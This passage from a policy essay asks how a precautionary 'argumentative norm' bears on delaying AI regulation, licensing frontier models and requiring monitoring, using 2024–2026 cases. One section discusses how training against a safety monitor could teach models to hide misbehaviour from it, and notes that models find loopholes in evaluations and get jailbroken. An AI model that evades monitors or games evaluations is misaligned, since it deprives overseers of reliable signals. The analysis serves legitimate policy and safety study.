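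None of these reasons is that the harm is unproved, so the norm allows them all. Thierer wanted the pause to give innovators "breathing space" and the market time to grow, although "learning period" does sound like waiting for proof. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute came closest to giving a reason the norm bars when he called for rules that are "consistent and evidence-based" in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements. If "evidence-based" meant that states must first prove the harm, the norm excludes that part of his reason but still allows his argument for consistency, which supports a single national standard.

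Oddly, Newsom received a mixed verdict after taking the threat seriously and explaining his reasoning, while Thierer's argument does not violate the norm because he did not weigh catastrophic harm at all. The norm concerns the misuse of a lack of proof, so a politician can avoid violating it by never mentioning the danger.

The duty to give estimates would partly close this gap, because Thierer would have to say how well existing law protects people against a catastrophe. Product liability claims compensate victims after an injury, and the threat of a claim may make a company more careful. But a company can lose no more than it owns, and an attack with an engineered virus could cost far more than that. Thierer would also need a better measure of cost than a count of bills, since legislatures pass only some of them. Cruz's growth figures cover shale drilling as well as software, so they are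 weak evidence of what safety duties would cost a few frontier developers.

A moratorium on state AI laws postpones protection unless an equally protective federal law replaces them. The 2025 proposal, which never became law, included no such replacement, so it would have postponed protection. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of its supporters, later called it "very misunderstood" and said that the federal government should "go first", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). More recent drafts are closer to a replacement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that includes a shorter suspension within a wider federal framework. In September 2026, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)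 that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI firms and letting the federal government block models.

### Delay in Brussels and London

The European Union provided an unusually clear case of postponement in 2026, because it kept most of the duties and moved the date. On 16 June the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to delay parts of the EU's AI Act. The delay was meant to allow the necessary standards and support measures to be put in place first, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Duties on high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and border control now start on 2 December 2027. Duties on systems built into products such as lifts and toys start on 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree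 Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that without the technical standards, companies could not be sure how to demonstrate compliance.

Most high-risk systems of this kind are not frontier models, so the AI norm would not strictly apply, but the same reasoning could easily come up in a frontier case. The norm allows this reason, so nothing has to be removed from the argument and its conclusion stands. Lofgren had made the same point about missing guidance, but she wanted to set the bill aside, while the EU kept its duties in law with a fixed date. The date also commits the EU to an estimate of when the standards will be ready, which anyone can check as the date approaches. A critic could still ask why companies should not do something simpler in the meantime.

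In Britain, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a frontier AI law on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if a legal step meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin reports that he also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release and said that no single country could pass such a law alone. Reynolds did not deny the danger. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. The norm allows his reasons, which concern a law's drawbacks and effectiveness, because its wording covers only uncertainty about the threat.

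The dispute then depends on what the companies would do. Officials fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, thinks that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne's view is more plausible if companies would accept a test to keep British customers, and Reynolds's is more plausible if they would rather leave. Under the norm, Reynolds may argue against a law by citing a loss of access that he cannot prove, but not by citing the lack of proof of an AI catastrophe. This asymmetry is deliberate, since the norm exists to protect people against one kind of excuse, but it makes the duty to give an estimate more important. A one-in-fifty chance that companies withdraw is a much weaker reason against a law than an even chance.

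Other British ministers had been less definite that autumn. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient". In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and referred him to a newspaper article for the government's approach. Neither statement gives any reason for holding off, barred or otherwise. An official who said only this much would obey the prohibition but fail the duty to explain. On 12 October, in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary", but he also gave a reason for holding off, much the same one as Reynolds gave. He said that no country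 could deal with the challenges alone, since developers distribute increasingly capable models openly.

All of these arguments rest on some quantity that their authors left out or only hinted at.

| Argument for delay | Sorting | Estimate that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom against SB 1047 | Mixed | The share of the danger that comes from models too small for the bill to cover |
| Lofgren's letter, from House Science Committee Democrats | Mixed, and nearest to barred | The chance that the tests of 2024 would have revealed a dangerous model |
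| Thierer for suspending state laws | Allowed | The cost of the state laws likely to pass, and the protection that existing law gives against catastrophe |
| The EU's delay, from the European Parliament | Allowed | The harm to expect before the new dates |
| Reynolds against a British law, from Constantin | Allowed | The chance that companies would withhold their models |

### Supporters of regulation

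The supporters of SB 1047 were not asking anyone to postpone protection, so the norm neither rules out their arguments nor strengthens them. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," Wiener said, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. This is a good answer to somebody who wants to see harm before acting, but it doesn't answer Newsom, who also did not want to wait for a catastrophe and thought that the bill covered the wrong models. Wiener needed evidence that his bill would reduce the danger without imposing an unreasonable burden. If he had argued that SB 1047 was necessary because nobody could show that the models were safe, he would have been arguing from ignorance.

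Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made a fuller case in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, written on the same day as Lofgren's letter. They were deeply concerned about severe risks from the next generation of AI, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it would not have required a licence. Leading researchers' concern is some evidence of a threat, and probably enough to make it credible, but it cannot establish how large the risk is when other experts disagree. The professors' claim that the bill would demand only the bare minimum of companies needs the same support as Lofgren's claim that it would drive them away. So does Wiener's statement to Lofgren, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that innovation and public safety are complementary.

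The norm does not require supporters to produce these estimates, but a legislature would be wise to ask both sides for them. If it asked only the opponents, supporters would win by default whenever nobody had good figures, and the argumentative norm would in practice become a prescriptive one.

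## Does the norm also cover doubts about whether regulation works?

The argumentative norm covers only doubts about whether an AI threat is real, so officials may still object that a measure would fail or do damage. Early action is unnecessary if the harm would never have come, ineffective if the harm comes anyway, and harmful if the measure itself does damage. People often use the word "uncertainty" for all three doubts.

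The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a puzzle by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that contains all three. A lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. The authorities could add a large amount of iron acetate, which would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the iron would save the lake, others think the lake will recover by itself, and others think it will die regardless. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

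| | Iron would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Two decision rules that philosophers have offered as precautionary give different answers in this case. Maximin selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, which is doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12 and the iron's is −17. Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best result in the same column. That option is the iron, which can fall short by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7. The rules differ only because the iron might be useless. Without the last column, which represents that possibility, maximin would select the iron too.

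Someone who goes by average results would add the iron if its chance of saving the lake is above 5/12, or about 42%. Adding it gains 7 points if it saves the lake and loses 5 if it doesn't, whether the lake recovers anyway or dies anyway. The argumentative norm treats those last two cases differently. Authorities cannot justify postponing the treatment by saying that nobody has proved the lake is in danger, but they can say that it is probably past saving or that the iron would harm too many animals. The arithmetic doesn't support this distinction, so its defence has to be historical. Governments have repeatedly used missing proof of harm to delay protection, as they did with asbestos and lung disease.

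### How "cost-effective" lets the other doubts in

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration does not specify what the uncertainty must be about, so someone could read it as covering uncertainty about remedies as well. That reading is hard to defend because the prohibition protects only "cost-effective" measures, and a measure that prevents nothing is not cost-effective. An official who argues that a rule would not work is therefore arguing that the prohibition does not apply to it.

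Damage from the measure counts as a cost, though how much of it should be included is open to dispute. The 1992 climate convention, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) quotes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, asks for cost-effective measures "so as to ensure global benefits at the lowest possible cost", which sounds mostly like money. In *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, the Finnish philosopher Marko Ahteensuu (2007) thinks that "cost-effective" in the Rio text may well cover a wider range of losses. His reading suits a safety norm better, because otherwise the norm would protect a cheap measure that killed people. The AI version of the norm leaves less room for argument, since it mentions only uncertainty "about that threat".

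An official can still disguise the barred reason as a doubt about the measure. "Licensing would achieve nothing" may mean that developers would move abroad, or that there is no proven danger for a licence to prevent. The test is whether the objection would still hold if the danger were certain. Developers could still move abroad, but the objection that the danger is unproven would no longer apply.

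The norm is harder to apply when an official says that nobody understands the threat well enough to design a remedy. This objection can pass the test, since people may be sure of a danger and still not know how it will arise. It is a good reason to oppose a rule that prescribes one particular technical safeguard, but a poor reason to oppose requiring developers to guard their models against theft, because that would help against many kinds of misuse.

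### The dilemma as now stated

The norm applies to less of the evidence dilemma than it did in January 2025. Bengio and colleagues no longer warn that acting early could lead to unnecessary measures. A minister who postpones a law because it might be ineffective or harmful complies with the norm, so the norm no longer weakens the case for holding back as they now describe it. The norm still applies to the other half of the dilemma, because they also warn against waiting for conclusive evidence, and a minister who insists on conclusive proof of the threat is giving a reason that the norm rules out.

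The new wording also fits the actual disputes better, because Newsom and Reynolds both claimed that a law would do damage. Newsom warned of a false sense of security, and Reynolds warned of lost access to frontier models.

Google DeepMind's position combines the two concerns. In the company's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that precautionary mitigations are "more likely to be counterproductive" because they rest on limited evidence. For most risks, they would release a technology in stages, watch for problems and then tighten the safeguards. But although they would defer addressing the most speculative risks, they would not wait for conclusive evidence of harms "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They compare such harms to the fear, during the Manhattan Project,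 that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, which scientists had to rule out by theory because they could not safely test it.

A developer can refuse to wait for proof of a threat and still reject a particular safeguard as likely to do more harm than good. These views are consistent, and holding both complies with the norm.

### When a safeguard backfires

Shah and colleagues also write that premature regulation can often backfire, but their example is weak. They point out that airline deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. In the United States, deregulation removed controls on fares and routes and left the safety rules in place. The example is good evidence that some regulation is expensive and ineffective at protecting people, but it doesn't show that a safety measure can increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

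Their paper has a better example, about monitors, which are systems that watch an AI model for bad behaviour. A developer might naturally use the monitor in training, by penalising the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm. This trains the model to avoid alarms, which it could do either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor's signal out of training.

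A law that required developers to train away everything their monitors flagged could make frontier models more dangerous, even if every developer obeyed it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous habit, and that the monitor would catch it nine times in ten. The chance of an unnoticed habit is then 2%. If training against the monitor halved the chance of the habit to 10%, but the monitor then caught it only three times in ten, the chance of an unnoticed habit would rise to 7%. These figures are invented, and the training could turn out well if it removed more of the bad behaviour or did less to hide it. Shah and colleagues offer the point about training as a caution, not a measured result. It is plausible because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often find loopholes in evaluations.

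A measure that may fail calls for different reasoning from one that may backfire. In the earlier example, a testing duty prevents one in ten catastrophes and is worth its cost if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is above 1%. If there is only an even chance that the duty works, it prevents one in twenty on average, and the threshold rises to 2%. A grave enough threat can still justify it. Chisholm and Clarke, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that minimax regret similarly recommends even a measure of doubtful effectiveness when the expected damage without it is large enough.

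But suppose the duty is as likely to increase the number of catastrophes by a tenth as to reduce it by a tenth. On average it prevents none, so no level of danger can justify it. If it is more likely to backfire than to work, a greater danger strengthens the case against it. "The stakes are too high to do nothing" is therefore a bad answer to someone who fears that a measure will make the catastrophe more likely, though it is a reasonable answer to someone who fears that the measure will be useless.

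### A symmetrical norm

A government could extend the norm so that it treats uncertainty about measures in the same way as uncertainty about threats. The symmetrical norm could read:

*Where frontier AI poses a credible threat of serious or irreversible harm, lack of full scientific certainty about the threat, or about whether a measure against it would work or do damage, shall not count as a reason for postponing that measure.*

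The term "cost-effective" has to be removed from the norm, because officials could otherwise use it to reintroduce doubts about whether regulation works. Without the term, they could still object that a measure costs too much.

The best argument for extending the norm is that missing proof of effectiveness is as convenient an excuse for inaction as missing proof of harm. The UN panel found that the effects of AI governance are rarely measured, so almost every rule a legislature might consider lacks proof that it works, and many will lack it until some government tries them. Under the symmetrical norm, Reynolds could still argue that companies would probably withdraw their models from Britain, but not that Britain should hold off on regulating because nobody can be sure they would stay.

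The extension treats the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but both halves favour action. A supporter of a law could still press on by saying that nobody has proved it would backfire. As a remedy, Sandin and colleagues propose applying the precautionary principle to the measures it recommends. Ahteensuu similarly wants regulators to consider the risk from a precaution and the risk it addresses "symmetrically". For an argumentative norm, this would mean that nobody may dismiss a credible warning about a measure's dangers just because the dangers are unproven.

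### Does the paralysis objection return?

A principle that applies to its own remedies may seem to forbid everything. Sunstein made this paralysis objection famous. He attacked a very strong prescriptive principle, which requires governments to regulate any risk to people or the environment that has minimal scientific plausibility, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argued that this principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each of them creates risks.

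One of Sunstein's cases is the limit on arsenic in American drinking water, which the Clinton administration sought to lower from 50 parts per billion to 10. On the worst assumptions, the old limit led to over a hundred deaths a year. Each year, the new one would cost more than $200 million and might save as few as five lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that the expense would drive people from local water systems to private wells, which could contain far more arsenic. The strong principle would therefore both require the lower limit, because of the arsenic in tap water, and forbid it, because of the arsenic in wells. Sunstein found the same pattern in slow drug approval, which keeps both good and bad medicines from patients, and in bans on nuclear power, which may lead a country to burn more coal. He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because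 people neglect some of the risks.

The standard reply to Sunstein, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits largely to Randall, is that hardly anyone holds the principle he attacks. Most formulations apply only to severe dangers, so a minor side effect of regulation does not trigger them. The risks of regulating and of not regulating are also rarely equal. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein himself says that the strong version he attacks, unlike the weak one, is not limited to serious or irreversible damage, and he exempts the Rio wording from his criticism.

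This is a good reply for most rules, but it does not resolve cases like the monitor, where the safeguard could cause the very catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Both risks are then severe enough to trigger a prescriptive principle. Daniel Steel would accept a version of the principle only if it does not also recommend against the precaution it prescribes. Regulators can get such a version by requiring more evidence of a danger before the principle applies. If the evidence for the original danger is much better than the evidence that the safeguard will backfire, a higher requirement removes the contradiction by excluding the second risk. If the evidence for each is about equally good, the higher requirement excludes both, and the principle recommends nothing.

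Both the argumentative norm and the symmetrical one avoid the contradiction of forbidding every option, because they forbid only reasons. Whatever a minister chooses, some permissible reason could support it, even if it is not a very good one. Martin Peterson claimed to have proved that every serious formulation of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* reports that even he allowed that the principle could guide beliefs or serve as a meta-principle. A norm about which arguments count is such a meta-principle.

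A broad enough norm can still leave a minister with no basis for choosing. Suppose a government drops the word "full" from the symmetrical norm, so that the norm bars every appeal to weak evidence, and also applies it to warnings about the measure. One adviser says that a licensing law would save a million lives by preventing an engineered pandemic, and another says that it would lead to a million deaths by delaying new medicines. Neither has much evidence, but the minister may not discount either claim for that reason and so has no way to weigh them. The norm permits both passing the law and dropping it, but apart from the budget, the minister would have little to cite if required to explain the decision.

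Keeping "full" avoids this, because officials can then compare evidence and say which outcome is more likely. Even so, a government that wants to extend the norm should treat the two doubts about measures differently. It could bar the objection that a measure has not been proved effective, since a useless measure usually wastes little more than its cost. But it should let officials cite credible evidence that a measure would backfire, even when that evidence is far from proof. A regulator could then require developers to monitor their models before anyone had proved that monitoring works, but would still have to take seriously the warning against training on the monitor's alarms.

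## Does the norm settle whether frontier models should need a licence?

The argumentative norm does not settle whether frontier models should need a licence. It removes one objection to licensing but gives no reason in favour of it. Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) as one way to enforce safety standards. By 2026 two senators were pushing for a vote on a similar scheme, and American officials had twice held back a finished model without any licensing law.

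### From application to decision

A licensing law first has to define the models it covers. Legislators can use the computing power used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

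Legislators could instead decide which models need a licence by what the models can do. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. Such a definition can cover a model that reached the frontier with less computing power, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it. The threshold also rises as the field advances, so a model that needed a licence one year might not need one the next, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

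The developer then submits evidence. An application might contain evidence like that in Anthropic's account of its preparations for Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past the model's safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company also planned to watch for misuse after release, and kept customers' data for 30 days to study attacks.

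Officials then decide. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would run the evaluations. In practice, the Commerce Department took the lead in 2026, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran tests.

The hardest part of the law to write is the rule for what officials should do when the evidence is inconclusive. They could refuse permission, grant it, ask for more tests, or let a few vetted customers use the model in the meantime. The law also has to say whether a missed deadline counts as permission or refusal, because an agency without enough staff would let every model through under the first rule and effectively ban them under the second.

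### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Energy Department would have 90 days to start an evaluation programme. Nobody could deploy a covered model in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with the programme. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent system, and update it at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

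The bill is licensing if compliance means that a model must pass the tests before it goes on sale. If the developer only has to take part in the tests, the bill is monitoring with a severe penalty, because a model could do badly and still be sold. The permanent plan could turn this monitoring into licensing.

The two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. They wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm agents could do to computer networks, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). If they are right that the incidents removed those doubts, the norm is hardly needed for hacking, though it still matters for biological weapons and loss of control, where the evidence is thinner.

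The bill's critics mostly object to AI regulation in general. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", which the norm allows as an argument about the downsides of regulation. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The norm's wording does not cover this flat denial, since Trump did not say that the danger was unproved. He should still have given his readers some evidence that the threat is not credible, but he listed other supposed hoaxes instead.

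Supporters of lighter rules have a more specific alternative in mandatory disclosure. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a law would give the public more information about a model but would not let officials block its release.

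### What the US government did in 2026

The American government restricted frontier models in 2026 while officially rejecting licences. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking companies for early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30. The order also stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the Center for American Progress points out.

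Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, an export control directive, to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and was offering Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a limited group of organisations. The company could not separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that a jailbreak found by Amazon prompted the directive, and that the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic had built a system to block such attempts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

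The directive was a binding order, though it is often grouped with the government's requests to AI companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The directive came after release, whereas a licensing agency would normally decide beforehand.

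Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration worked out how to test new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. CAISI then ran further tests, and the Commerce Department approved a public launch, as the newsletter *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week* reports. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. It would have broken no licensing law by refusing the request, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models offline.

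In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order called for, and kept it secret. Officials describe it as voluntary, but outsiders cannot check what companies are expected to do, what standard a model has to meet, or what happens to a company that declines.

In the Accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to build internal controls, to try to keep their systems from hacking others, and to let independent auditors assess whether the systems work as intended. Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). It had no dates until December, when Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies would hire the auditors by the end of the year and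 have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| Measure | What it was | Could the company lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A binding order after release, which officials later lifted for Fable 5 | No |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | A request, followed by official approval | Yes, at some risk |
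| White House framework, August | Officially voluntary, with unpublished terms | Officially yes |
| Accord, September | A voluntary commitment | Yes |

The Center for American Progress concludes that these steps, apart from the Accord, which came later, amount to a de facto licensing system. Its argument is strongest for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for approval and officials spoke as if they had the authority to give it. But no rule yet required permission for a frontier model. The government could withdraw models and had done so once, and companies preferred not to test that power again. Under a licensing system, a developer would at least know in advance what it had to show.

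Congress had not filled the gap by early December. In late September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican had blocked a bill by Democratic Senator Mark Warner. In the House, Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as still in committee. The bill combines audits and incident reports with an emergency power, and the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart".

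### What the norm removes, and what it leaves

The case for a licence assumes that a frontier model might cause grave harm, that a review before release would catch a useful share of the dangerous models, that the harm avoided would outweigh the delay and other burdens, and that no less burdensome measure would do nearly as well. The norm prevents people from rejecting the first assumption merely because scientists have not proved it, but it does not help establish the other three.

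Anthropic's protest against the June directive shows how little the norm may change. The company wrote that nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, which comes close to the reason the norm bars. But it also argued that withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody, because other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. These last two arguments would hold even if the danger of AI-assisted hacking were certain, so the protest would be about as strong without the first.

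The main objections to licensing concern the licence itself, so they would still apply if the threat were proven, though most would seem minor if catastrophe were certain.

A review delays a product that people want. Trump wrote that strongly implemented regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", but the 2026 restrictions were short. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 after its preview and was without Fable 5 for 19 days. The restrictions also burdened customers. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to trace every internal tool that might call the banned models and to find out which employees were foreign nationals. Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that much of this burden came from acting late, because a business loses less when officials hold back a model it has not yet built anything on.

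Licensing could concentrate the market, because a large company can afford a compliance department more easily than a small one, and companies that already hold licences gain from rules that keep others out. In September, 28 organisations ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Publishing the rules would meet much of their complaint, which was about secrecy. A threshold of 10^26 operations also exempts most small developers, but a newcomer who wants to compete at the frontier would still face the same fixed costs as Google with far less revenue.

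The Center for American Progress also warns that whoever grants licences can favour some groups over others. It imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and denying it to the Democrats. The Center still thinks a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, as long as the government must disclose its use, the courts can review it and Congress can override it.

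A licence is only as good as the tests behind it, and officials could easily set a standard that doesn't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If so, an agency that demanded perfect resistance would refuse every model. An agency that looked only for universal jailbreaks would do better. Britain's AI Security Institute found some in GPT-5.6 "within hours", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, and OpenAI says it fixed them before the public release. That is decent evidence that testing before release can make a model safer, although it doesn't show how many weaknesses the testers missed.

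Critics of licensing say that weak tests would give official approval to dangerous models. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that voluntary testing achieves little if evaluators cannot verify that a model is safe and the company can ignore them anyway. A licence would make the company listen, but evaluators still could not verify safety. It might even make that problem worse, because people tend to trust a model more once the government has approved it.

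Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks the June order in effect created an involuntary licensing regime without clear safety standards, which could slow American developers and help China. The newsletter *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* reports his view. The Center for AI Safety wrote in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had narrowed the gap with the best American models but generally did not match them. It also reports that in July Xi Jinping called for oversight to be "precise and effective" and for measures to forestall a loss of control, although Trump claimed that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

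How much a licence would delay developers depends on the stage at which it applies. If officials take two weeks to review each finished model, every release comes two weeks late, but the delays do not add up, because the developer can train the next model in the meantime. If developers need permission to start training, each delay also pushes back the next model, so the delays accumulate. Ball's worry is therefore much stronger against licences for training than against quick reviews before release. It is also stronger if developers do not know the standard, because they cannot prepare to meet it.

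To license frontier models, an agency needs people who can test them, and AI companies want to hire the same people. One House draft would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay technical experts more, according to the news site ArcaMax. That is a large sum for a testing centre, but less than it costs to develop a single leading model. Supporters of licensing can point out that CAISI tested GPT-5.6 in about two weeks, though its job would be harder if three companies released models in the same month.

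I think weak tests are the most serious of these problems, because solving the others depends partly on testing. Better tests would shorten reviews, make refusals easier to defend in court and leave officials less room for favouritism. More money and clear public rules would help with capacity and concentration, but an agency would still not know what to do with a model it did not understand.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

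Two laws that both let officials stop a dangerous model can differ in how they treat a model whose safety is unclear. Under a veto law, a developer may release a model unless the agency objects. Under a strict licence, the developer may not release it until the agency is satisfied that it is safe. Anthropic supports a power roughly like the veto, since it wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

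Suppose an agency reviews 100 models and finds 60 safe and 5 dangerous, with no clear result for the other 35. The veto law would allow the release of 95 models, and the strict licence would allow 60. The two laws differ only in how they treat the 35 models with no clear result.

The argumentative norm rules out only one extreme version of the veto, in which officials need conclusive proof of danger before they can block a model. Such a law would make the lack of conclusive proof a reason not to act, which the norm forbids. The norm allows both a veto that officials could use on reasonable suspicion and the strict licence. Supporters of "no release until safety is shown" therefore have to defend it separately, as a rule about the burden of proof.

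An agency can refuse a licence without concluding that the model is dangerous, just as a bank can refuse a loan without concluding that the customer will default, so the commitment is not an argument from ignorance. But the agency needs a reason to refuse, and a good reason would be based on comparing the loss from holding back a safe model with the harm from releasing a dangerous one.

A licensing agency would also consider whether more time would help. Suppose, for illustration, that another month of testing costs $1 billion in lost benefits, and that a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage. If the tests were certain to expose any danger, the extra month would be worthwhile when the chance of danger was above 1%. If the tests had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing it, the chance of danger would have to be above 10%. Weak tests therefore undermine the usual defence of delay,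 which is that more testing may reveal a danger. An agency that expects to learn nothing more has to argue that the model is too risky to release at all.

The case for strictness is stronger when a mistake is permanent. Anthropic was able to disable Fable 5 on the day it received the directive because customers reached the model through the company's own service. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot take them back. A legislature might sensibly require proof of safety for downloadable models and use a veto for those offered only through the developer's service, though even a quick withdrawal does not undo an attack that has already happened.

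The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes much further than any of these laws. Its signatories, who include Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

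The norm helps the signatories answer critics who say that nobody has proved superintelligence dangerous. It does not justify a prohibition, especially one that lasts until scientists broadly agree on safety. Experts already disagree by decades about when large-scale harm might arrive, so that consensus could take a very long time. The signatories can answer that a long wait is justified because losing control of such a system might be irreversible. That argument is substantial, but it rests on the size and permanence of the possible loss rather than on the norm, and critics may still weigh that loss against the medicines and other benefits that people would go without.

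The demand for public support is independent of scientific uncertainty, because even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would remain until the public accepted it. To defend that demand, the signatories need a view about who is entitled to make such a decision.

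## Does the norm settle whether to require monitoring and testing?

The argumentative norm does not require governments to monitor or test frontier models, though it comes closer to requiring this than to requiring a licence. Supporters of monitoring can argue that a minister who is not allowed to use missing evidence as an excuse should at least help to obtain it. This is a good argument, but it relies mostly on a separate premise, that a government should reduce its ignorance of a grave threat when it can do so cheaply.

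### From a barred excuse to a duty to look

The full argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI poses a credible threat of serious or irreversible harm.
2. A government may not postpone cost-effective protection on the ground that the harm is not yet proved.
3. The government lacks evidence that would help it choose between licensing, lighter duties and waiting.
4. Monitoring would supply a useful part of that evidence at low cost.
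5. A government that faces a grave threat should reduce its ignorance of the threat when it can do so cheaply.
6. Therefore, the government should require monitoring.

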